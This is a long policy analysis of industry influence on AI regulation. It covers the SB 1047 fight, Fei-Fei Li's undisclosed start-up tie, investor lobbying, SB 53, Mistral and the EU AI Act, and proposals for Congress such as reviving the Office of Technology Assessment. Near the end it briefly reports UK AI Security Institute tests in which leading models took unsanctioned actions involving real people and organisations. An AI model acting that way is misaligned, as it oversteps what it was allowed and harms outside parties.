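Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, became known as the "godmother of AI" for creating ImageNet, a database of pictures that researchers used to train and test image recognition. In August 2024 she argued in Fortune (2024) that SB 1047 would punish developers, hold back open-source AI and hamper academic research without fixing the problems it was meant to solve. She was the chief executive of World Labs, a start-up whose first $230 million came from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. Andreessen Horowitz was campaigning against the bill.

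The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the article did not mention World Labs. He adds that a letter from Democratic members of Congress and a statement by former Speaker Nancy Pelosi both cited the article prominently without mentioning the company. Pelosi called Li one of the top AI thinkers in the world. The start-up wasn't secret, and Fortune's own news report had mentioned it by the time the governor decided on the bill in late September. But the lawmakers who cited Li gave their readers no reason to think she had a stake in the matter.

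Several of the critics' main claims can be checked, because they concern what the bill required, not how dangerous AI is. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, relayed Li's article to its members and added its own objections in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*.

| Claim | Who made it | What the bill provided |
|---|---|---|
| A "kill switch" rule would hold back open-source AI | Li | The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled |
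| A developer is liable when somebody misuses its model | Li, and CalChamber in broader terms | A duty of reasonable care, limited to very severe harm |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Perjury penalties for lying to the state, which Wiener removed in August |
| The state would set up a new regulator | CalChamber | True until Wiener removed it in August |
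| Firms renting out computing power must judge whether a customer plans to train a covered model | CalChamber | True |

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, checked Li's claims at the time (Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*). He pointed out that the shutdown duty ended once an open-source model left its developer's control, and that developers had to take only "reasonable safeguards" against severe risks, many of which were safeguards companies had already promised. Li's worry had some basis in earlier drafts, because Wiener clarified the shutdown duty only in June. Liability would have given her a better argument than the kill switch, and a fair objection to the final text, because a developer that can't recall a released model but might still have to answer for a disaster has a reason not to release it.

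Li had a commercial tie, and at least two of her claims gave lawmakers a misleading picture of the bill, but it is much less clear that she made the claims because of the tie. World Labs had $230 million and would have had to spend nearly half of it on one model before the bill applied, so it had little to fear from the bill directly. Li had worked in universities for most of her career and may simply have been worried about the bill's effect on them.

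It is also unclear whether her article changed any lawmaker's mind. Members of Congress from the San Francisco area had many constituents in the industry, and a politician who has already decided to oppose a bill will look for a professor to quote. Congress had no vote on a California bill, so if the letters mattered, it was as cues to Governor Gavin Newsom.

### The investors

Andreessen Horowitz's commercial tie to AI was obvious, because the firm invests in AI companies. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, calls Casado, a partner at the firm, a particularly forceful voice among the venture capitalists who opposed SB 1047, and describes their campaign as successful.

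The firm's worst claim was that developers could go to jail for failing to predict what a customer would do. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated it in a letter for founders to sign, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz repeated it on a podcast. The bill didn't make that a crime. At that stage, it required developers to certify to the state that they were following the rules, and anyone who lied in a certificate could face a perjury charge. Wiener wrote to both organisations that July to correct the claim and then took the perjury language out of the bill. Honest founders were never at risk of prison, but someone who had heard about SB 1047 only from an investor could easily have thought they were.

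The firm also downplayed the danger itself. One reason people worry about losing control of AI is that nobody can reliably read a model's reasoning from its inner workings, which is the aim of interpretability research. According to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, Marc Andreessen's lobbyists were spreading the false claim that interpretability had been "resolved". This fits the charge of downplaying risk better than anything else in the SB 1047 fight, though no lawmaker is on record as having relied on the claim.

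In December 2024 Casado told a conference that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation on regulation. Eight months later the founders of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, were backing Leading the Future, a super PAC that later spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores.

### What the companies' letters changed

Companies also wrote to Wiener and Newsom directly, and some of these letters had a visible effect. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. It wanted him to drop the proposed regulator and bar the state from suing developers over their safety practices before any harm had happened. In August Wiener removed the regulator and the perjury penalties, and mostly limited lawsuits brought before a disaster to cases of imminent threat. He also changed the requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety to one to take "reasonable care",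 a standard that judges already use in negligence cases. Wiener said that he hadn't accepted everything Anthropic asked for but had met its main concerns and those of many others in the industry.

Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the amended bill, and OpenAI said that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill, but the final text had no general exception for them.

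Wiener clearly acted on advice from Anthropic, which had an interest in the bill. But the company's letter was mostly an argument about how to regulate, not a factual claim that someone could disprove. Whether the amendments improved the bill depends on what one wants from it. A company trying to shut out rivals wouldn't have asked for lighter duties, as Anthropic did, and one trying to avoid all rules wouldn't have then given the bill lukewarm support.

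SB 1047 is weak evidence for the general charge that leading AI developers exaggerate risks to burden smaller rivals. The bill's threshold spared nearly every start-up, while its rules would have burdened the leading developers, and most of them tried to stop it. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing system in 2023, but a year later OpenAI fought this milder state bill. The charge that companies downplay risks to avoid regulation fits OpenAI better, although a company can believe that AI is dangerous and still object to each state writing its own rules.

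### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He called it too broad, and in his veto message he also objected that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones could turn out to be as dangerous. The second objection is nearly the opposite of Li's complaint that the rules would catch budding coders, and his stated reasons don't include the kill switch or jail. He then asked a group led by Li to propose new guardrails, which looks like deference to a critic of the bill. But he had also heard from the state's largest companies, which would explain a veto even if Li's article had no influence.

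In June 2025 the group, led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders be able to check companies' claims. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on these recommendations. The legislature passed it in September (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

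| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers write one and publish a redacted copy | Large developers publish one |
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Reasonable care | None beyond following the published plan |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

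Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the vote. The companies avoided the parts of SB 1047 that would have cost them most, but they still became subject to a binding law that many of them had said California shouldn't pass. Li's role in the law is evidence against the idea that her investors dictated her views, since Andreessen Horowitz wanted less state regulation and her group recommended more. A cynic could reply that disclosure was the mildest rule still available.

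### Mistral and the French position

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament negotiates the text with the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. In 2023 Parliament wanted the AI Act to put binding duties on the makers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. The talks stalled that November because France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper they proposed codes of conduct for the makers of these models, at first without penalties.

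Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in spring 2023, was France's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, helped to set it up. As an official he had been known as a critic of the technology industry, but after joining Mistral he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. He also helped to organise an open letter in June 2023 in which more than 150 executives warned that the European Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. Two of the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, independently brought up his case.

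O's tie to Mistral was plain, and his position changed more than Li's or Hendrycks's. But his argument wasn't clearly false. Mistral said that governments should regulate what people do with AI, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants, rather than the underlying model. This view is respectable, and many people without shares in Mistral hold it. It is also one-sided, because rules on uses do nothing about a model that helps someone build a weapon, a use no company offers as a product.

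The case for protecting a European champion also weakened in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested in the company. Negotiators had already agreed on the text, but Parliament had not yet held its final vote. Some members of the Parliament complained that Mistral had lobbied them as Europe's independent alternative to the large American companies.

France took the position Mistral wanted, but that doesn't prove Mistral was the reason. President Macron wanted a French technology industry long before Mistral existed. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, to protect, but Italy had no start-up of similar standing and signed the same paper. A former minister who is still on good terms with the people drafting France's position could plausibly have influenced its details. Nobody has published drafts, meeting notes or similar records that would show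 this.

France got less than it had asked for. The December 2023 agreement put binding duties on every maker of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations count as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. Their makers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Developers that release a model openly are excused from some of the paperwork unless it poses systemic risk. The three governments' idea survived in a reduced form, because companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Mistral's models were almost certainly below the 10²⁵ threshold at the time, so the company avoided the heaviest duties for the moment without an exemption of its own.

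Larger companies had been asking for a concession on open-source software for much longer. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, quote Google's 2021 response to the first draft of the AI Act, which asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the law because it was "critically important to AI innovation". They treat the final Act as granting this, but it did so only in part. Open-source systems still fall under the Act if they are high-risk, do something it prohibits, or are subject to its transparency rules.

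### What people who watch the lobbying say

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks in the United States, Britain and the European Union. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it, so a company that lobbies for a good law doesn't meet the definition.

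Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and two doubted it. One said that developers weren't yet trying to create regulatory barriers because their products weren't yet profitable. Another said such barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described a subtler tactic, in which a large company wants its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

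| How industry influences policy | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as stressing competition with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics, such as research funding | 10 |
| Managing information, mostly by withholding it | 9 |
| Status, meaning the prestige of founders and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

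Most interviewees in the study did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. These were impressions from a small sample, partly drawn from the researchers' contacts. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, which gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, so the study has a tie too. The interviews took place before the main fight over SB 1047, which went roughly as most interviewees had expected.

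The study also shows that "capture" is hard to apply. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and innovation in only a few, but someone who puts innovation first will see a strict law as the failure. Wei and colleagues add that companies sometimes accuse others of capture for their own benefit, and one of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz's written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on large language models. A firm that would profit from weak rules has an obvious motive to say that its rivals are behind strict ones.

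Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing governments as complicit. The University of Edinburgh's summary of their work, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, lists former policymakers who advise or work for AI companies, large political donations, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. The shareholdings are a serious tie, but to show that an official's shares changed a rule, one would also need to know what the official would have done without them.

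### Safety language as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge make a more specific version of the downplaying charge, arguing that companies can use safety work itself to hold off regulation. They draw on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on software designed to reduce the cost of obeying the law, and compare the AI companies' tactic to backburning, in which firefighters light a small controlled fire to stop a large one. A company that publishes its own safety framework gives legislators a reason to think the job is already done.

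Their best example is how companies talk about evaluations, the tests of what a model can do. Developers promise in their safety frameworks to take stronger precautions once a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level. This only makes sense if the tests are reliable. But when legislators propose binding rules, developers say the science of testing is too young. Amodei wrote in his response to SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the science of measuring AI risk was "nascent".

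The two positions are less contradictory than Yew and Judge suggest. A test can be good enough for a company to act on, since its own staff can correct mistakes, but not good enough to write into a law that may take years to change. Amodei's response also welcomed the idea of pushing companies to improve the science, and overall it leaned towards signing the bill. His response is therefore a weaker example of safety language used against regulation than OpenAI's letter, which opposed the bill outright.

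Yew and Judge say they don't consider the safety techniques ineffective or the companies insincere. They describe what the language can do, but don't measure whether it changed any legislator's mind. Even so, the pattern gives aides a useful question to ask. A company that says the tests are too immature for a law should be able to say which results would make them mature enough, and by when.

### Who brings evidence

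If companies used their knowledge to overwhelm officials, their written submissions should be full of research. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this with public comments, which anyone can send when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests. Removing very short submissions, duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files left 2,664, including 709 from businesses. They used an AI model to find the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of the same length.

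| Commenter | All sources cited, compared with businesses | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | about the same |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites in their public comments. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't gain an information advantage through public comments alone. They find these results hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy, and suspect those calls may be a way to delay rules.

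Organisations in every group commonly cited their own work. More than half of the 779 organisations counted did so at least once, and 38, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made over half of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. This is a modest warning sign, since preprints are normal in AI and the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

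The counts can't show whether a source was good or a comment described it fairly. A company's most valuable evidence is often its own internal testing, which it can describe without citing anything. Comments also go to agencies, not legislators, and companies have other ways to reach Congress.

Tran and colleagues don't know what effect the citations had either, because few of the proposals have become rules. They review a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time, when an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, apparently to protect the rule in court. A legislator who quotes an expert may likewise be defending a decision already made, which is another reason to be cautious about concluding that Li's article influenced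 Pelosi.

### People with ties often know most

Wei and colleagues say that some industry participation in policy is inevitable and desirable, particularly on AI, where companies have technical knowledge and can see things that regulators can't. One interviewee said that almost all credible leaders on AI policy either work in industry or would take a job there after government. At an academic conference on fairness in AI, another interviewee asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

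A rule that ignored anyone with a commercial tie would have excluded Hendrycks, Li and Anthropic from the debate on SB 1047. Hendrycks has written some of the most widely used tests of what AI models can do, Li helped start the modern field of image recognition, and Anthropic suggested the "reasonable care" standard that replaced a vaguer one. Such a rule could also deprive Congress of useful testimony. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials who used to fight cybercrime. The witnesses gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company.

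This defence is stronger for questions about technology, such as how a model behaves under test or what an audit would involve, than for questions about what a bill requires. Li's most influential mistakes were about the text of the bill, and her work on image recognition gave her no special authority there. An aide could have caught them by spending an hour with the current version. The members of Congress who cited her seem to have treated her reputation in image recognition as evidence about the bill. In seven of the interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, interviewees named this kind of status as a source of industry influence.

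The defence also depends on the assumption that industry supplies knowledge nobody else would. That seems wrong for published research, since most of what appeared in the public comments came from universities and civil society groups. The assumption is more accurate for facts known only inside a company, where legislators have little choice but to listen to people with a stake in the outcome.

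## What would make lawmakers less dependent on a few interested advisers?

Legislators can't do without advisers who have a stake in AI, because AI companies know things about their models that nobody else does. But Congress could hire more of its own staff to check the advice, and it could find out more about who funds outside advisers. Some proposals to do this are bills with sponsors, while others haven't been drafted. Most have possible weaknesses, since funding statements do little for an office that has no time to read them, and a public body can also come under outside influence or have its budget cut by the next majority.

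### Reopening the Office of Technology Assessment

On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed in 1995. Three other Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, joined him. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, a board of House and Senate members from both parties would set priorities and approve major studies. Any member or committee could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to answer within 14 days. Each year the director would report publicly on how the office had handled requests from each party.

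The deadline responds to an old complaint. LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA* points out that the office mostly wrote long reports, which often took years. Such an office can work faster. Germany's parliament kept its equivalent, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out, according to Transformer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that the OTA closed because too few members used it. Committee leaders requested its studies and other members got only summaries, so most of Congress had little reason to defend it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the majority that closed the OTA also cut committee staff, whom members did use. Still, letting every member ask questions should win the new office more support, provided it can keep up. The GAO's technology team gave Congress over 90 technical consultations in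 a year, according to Dodaro (2025), who ran the agency at the time. If one in five members asked the new office one question a year, it would get more requests than that.

The OTA's early years also show how a public adviser can be captured. By 1977 its first director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over, and members of its board had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped choosing the office's staff and advisory panels. In 1984 the office refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and by 1988 the press was calling it nonpartisan. That recovery took most of a decade, and a new office might not get that long. Takano's bill would also let the new office borrow experts from industry for up to a year. The bill calls for measures against conflicts of interest, but an engineer on leave from a frontier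 developer would have much the same divided loyalty as a fellow on a company's payroll.

The bill doesn't specify a budget. The most recent request is for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. That is less than a seventh of what the OTA cost in today's dollars.

| Option | Cost per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
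| OTA when it closed | $22 million, or about $45 million today | About 33 reports a year on average |
| An equivalent office now, as Zach Graves estimates | About $100 million | The same role in a Congress that relies less on committees |
| Restarting the OTA, as the House proposed in 2019 | $6 million | A small office |
| Bill for GAO's technology team | $13.4 million | A team that already has more than 100 people |
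| Twenty AI specialists on House committees | $2.4 million | Salaries only, at the median for professional committee staff |

Graves, a policy analyst, has long argued for reviving the OTA and so has reason to want it well funded. Still, $6 million looks much too low for an office that has to answer 535 members within two weeks.

Even that much has been hard to get. The House Appropriations Committee approved the $6 million in 2019 (Behrens, 2019, *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*). The final spending law left it out, largely because of a review that Congress had ordered, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). The reviewers had considered that Congress had never agreed to bring the office back. Rep. Sean Casten objected that they shouldn't have weighed the politics at all (Office of Rep. Sean Casten, 2019). He had a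 point, since their reasoning counted past failures to revive the office against reviving it.

Takano introduced versions of his bill in 2019 and 2022, when Democrats controlled the House, so the coming Democratic majority doesn't guarantee that it will pass. The current bill will lapse in January. Even if it passes, it amends the 1972 law that created the OTA, and that law didn't stop Congress from closing the office by defunding it.

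### Enlarging the GAO's team

The GAO set up its technology team in 2019 to take over some of the OTA's work, and the team has since grown from 49 people. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst, calls it "better than nothing" but no replacement for the OTA. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would require the GAO to keep the team for at least ten years. Congress set up the commission to study biotechnology, but the bill also covers AI. The team would answer requests from any member, watch for new technologies, and tell every office at the start of each Congress which subjects it can analyse. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members to sponsor the bill.

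The $13.4 million comes to about $134,000 for each of 100 people, so it would probably maintain the team more than enlarge it. The fact sheet says the bill would "appropriate" this sum, but the draft text from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology only authorises it, so Congress would still have to approve the money every year.

A team inside the GAO is also exposed to the agency's disputes. The GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House rejects its authority to judge. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee voted in May to cut the agency's funding by a quarter, while Senate Republicans proposed a rise of nearly 6 per cent to $860 million. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. The GAO requested the higher figure, but says even that would leave it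 with about 10 per cent fewer staff than in late 2024. FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reports that almost 200 people left after last year's funding fights, when the agency escaped a proposed 40 per cent cut. Congress could therefore make the technology team permanent but, in the same year, shrink it over a dispute unrelated to technology.

The agency has had no permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025, and Republicans are trying to confirm one before Democrats take over. Whoever gets the job would appoint the team's director. The draft would give the team "complete research independence", but a head who disliked a study of AI could still choose a different director.

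### Committee staff and public fellows

Committees can hire AI specialists without a new law. The chairs who take over in January could pay for them from their own budgets, and Kosar notes that Congress can fund itself at whatever level it likes. But he explains that few politicians will argue for more staff, because voters tend to think Congress already has too many.

Hiring more committee staff would do the most to relieve the shortage of time, because each new aide can read bills, check companies' figures and phone critics, while another report only adds to the reading. Limited but encouraging evidence suggests that legislators trust staff. In one state legislature, they seemed to respond more to a staffer than to an advocate with the same facts. But the chair hires the aides, and a chair who is close to the industry will probably choose aides who are too. Aides may also lose their jobs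 when the majority changes.

Paying fellows with public money would weaken the link between donors and congressional offices. The Tech FUTURES draft would let the GAO employ science and technology fellows for up to two years, but they would work for the GAO, not for members. To replace the fellows Horizon places, Congress would have to pay for fellows in its own offices. Fifty of them at Horizon's 2023 base salary of $105,000 would cost a little over $5 million a year. Someone would still have to select them, and a committee of members might choose less well than TechCongress does.

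The other draft from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor to direct offices' questions to the right analysts. The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore would jointly choose the adviser, who would keep a database of fellows in both chambers. The database could be very useful if it listed who pays each fellow, but the fact sheet mentions only candidates and placements, not funders. It also describes monthly off-the-record briefings by experts from industry and academia on "the latest innovations and opportunities". Experts from an AI company could use such a briefing to promote its products, and people who weren't there couldn't correct them because the briefing would be off the record.

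### A caucus and a committee for AI

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus launched on 19 November 2026 with 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, according to Smalley's (2026) *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Its founders plan to have AI developers, independent experts and government officials brief members. They also want to give members outside the relevant committees the means to contribute to AI bills.

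That would help the members who now get their information late from a colleague or a lobbyist. But House caucuses generally have no budget, so the co-chairs' aides will have to find the speakers, and companies can most easily spare someone to speak. Last March, Don Beyer guessed how many House members were paying serious attention to AI, and the caucus has almost exactly that many founders. If they are mostly the same people, the caucus has so far organised the interested members without adding to them.

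Several senators want a full committee on AI. Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján, both Democrats, each called for a bipartisan select committee in September, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Luján said it would coordinate the existing committees without replacing them, but he didn't specify its members or exact powers. John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar proposal in November to both candidates for majority leader. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, responded with a plan that included a joint committee of both chambers, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*.

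Committee leaders were less enthusiastic. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Ted Cruz says that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders, who is in line for a chair, didn't immediately endorse the idea. Incoming House chairs have lobbied against a select panel in their chamber. The proposed joint committee lost its best-placed supporter, Van Hollen, when Schumer beat him on 1 December. Schumer's spokeswoman had said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs, which suggests that he will leave the subject to them.

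The chairs are defending their own power, but they also have a reasonable objection. An AI committee modeled on the House select committee on China, which can't send bills to the floor, would give members better advice but leave decisions with those who make them now. Hindustan Times reports that earlier working groups on AI produced only basic proposals and road maps.

A single committee might also be easier to capture, since lobbyists could concentrate on its members instead of spreading their efforts over eight committees. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that, two days after the election, more than 50 groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to choose chairs who refuse money from technology super PACs such as Leading the Future. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the organisers, is led by Brad Carson of Public First. If leaders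 applied the rule evenly, it would also count against members whom Carson's side had helped. The rule would be hard to apply in any case, because super PACs spend independently and candidates can't return the advertising.

### What more disclosure would have revealed

None of the new bodies would tell a member who pays the outside advisers. Critics have asked for disclosure from fellows and their sponsors, and similar rules could cover witnesses, draft bills and travel. The table applies each change to a case from the past three years.

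| Change | Case | What lawmakers would have learned | What would have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses and think tanks name the funders of their work on the subject | RAND and Georgetown experts at a Senate hearing in September 2023 | Open Philanthropy funded both institutions | Whether the money affected their views |
| Fellows' memos name who pays the fellow | Horizon fellows in the offices of Schumer's partners | The salaries came from Open Philanthropy | In later years, donors who gave to Horizon through donor-advised funds |
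| Offices publish draft text from outside groups | Anthropic's draft bill | Its clauses and the offices that had it, before the leak | Suggestions made by phone |
| Groups with lobbying affiliates can't pay for aides' trips | The trip to Austin in May 2026 | Nothing new, but the ITI Institute couldn't have paid for it | Dinners with lobbyists in Washington |

A funding statement takes a few seconds to read, but an aide who learns that Open Philanthropy funded two witnesses still needs time to find a third who disagrees with them. In practice, much of the scrutiny comes from journalists and opponents, as when Politico examined Horizon's list of fellows. Disclosure therefore seems to work better when an adviser has opponents who will use it. Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan after a hostile publication pointed it out, while members of Congress cited Fei-Fei Li without mentioning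 her company, World Labs, which was also public knowledge.

The rule on publishing outside draft text is the most valuable of these, because outsiders found several problems in Anthropic's bill within days of seeing it. If offices had to publish outside text only when they introduced a bill containing it, the rule would not have covered Anthropic's draft, which no member appears to have introduced. If they had to publish everything they received, small offices might refuse text they need, or lobbyists might dictate it in meetings. The rule would also have to apply to advocates, which would have made it easy to check Jason Green-Lowe's claim that three offices took his group's edits.

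A travel limit also deprives lawmakers of some knowledge, because aides learn things in a data centre that they can't learn from a memo. A broad ban would stop university seminars like the one MIT offered in 2026. A narrower rule could require sponsors to include a critic in every programme, or Congress could pay for the trips itself. Sending a dozen aides to Austin for three days would have cost taxpayers very little compared with the $5.3 billion in the Senate's draft budget for the legislative branch.

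### Putting opponents in the same room

The OTA's advisory panels brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed, and its reports set out options without recommending one. Committees and caucuses could use the same method for a single briefing at almost no cost. Each side would get the other's evidence beforehand and answer it in front of the members.

Pairing an adviser with a critic should help, as shown by the example in which the three best studies out of ten made a safeguard look about 11 points better than it was. If the critic brings the three worst studies, the errors cancel out and the average of all six is about right, even if the aide doesn't know there were ten. But if she brings three typical studies because she thinks that is more honest, the average is still more than five points too high. Pairing works best when both sides exaggerate equally, and it gives each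 of them a reason to exaggerate.

Congress rarely arranges for advisers to read each other's evidence and then argue about it. The House roundtable in April 2026 had a mixed panel but was not an exchange of this kind. AI executives and academics sat beside Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who does government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. According to the Associated Press, the panelists all stressed how capable AI was becoming. Beall warned that Congress risked losing the country's competitive edge if it ignored national security. Members mostly raised their own worries, and one asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI companies.

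House rules entitle the minority party to call some witnesses, but this produces disagreement along party lines, and experts on AI safety often disagree along other lines. Someone also has to choose the opposing speakers, and a chair could deliberately pick a weak critic. The caucus is a promising place to try paired briefings because its co-chairs come from both parties. Nobody has tested such briefings on AI with legislators, and a caucus could find out cheaply whether they work by assigning members to them at random.

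### Evaluators who report to Congress

Pairing can't produce facts that only a developer has, so for those lawmakers need someone with access to the company. Van Hollen's plan calls for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and Hickenlooper lists such evaluation among his priorities. The FRONTIER Act, which would require evaluators for the largest developers, has 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its evaluators would have to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent danger. Sending the same warning to the committees would matter most when the administration is unwilling to listen.

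There is some evidence that lawmakers use such findings. Luján's letter cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading models took unsanctioned actions involving real people and organisations. The results reached an American senator because the institute published them. Britain also lets the institute pay more than the civil service normally does, which helps it compete with AI companies for staff.

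An evaluator's report would be most useful when an incident stays inside a developer's systems. It could also show an office how many tests a company ran before presenting the best results. Developers would object that members might leak trade secrets. The GAO draft's rule forbidding fellows to disclose commercially valuable information is a possible model.

Reports to Congress could be too lenient because developers would still choose and pay their evaluators. It would be better if Congress's own analysts chose the evaluators and paid them from a fee on developers, though a company could then complain that politicians were picking its inspectors. Few offices could learn much from a technical report on a model without help from a group like the GAO's team, whose budget is still unsettled ahead of the December deadline.
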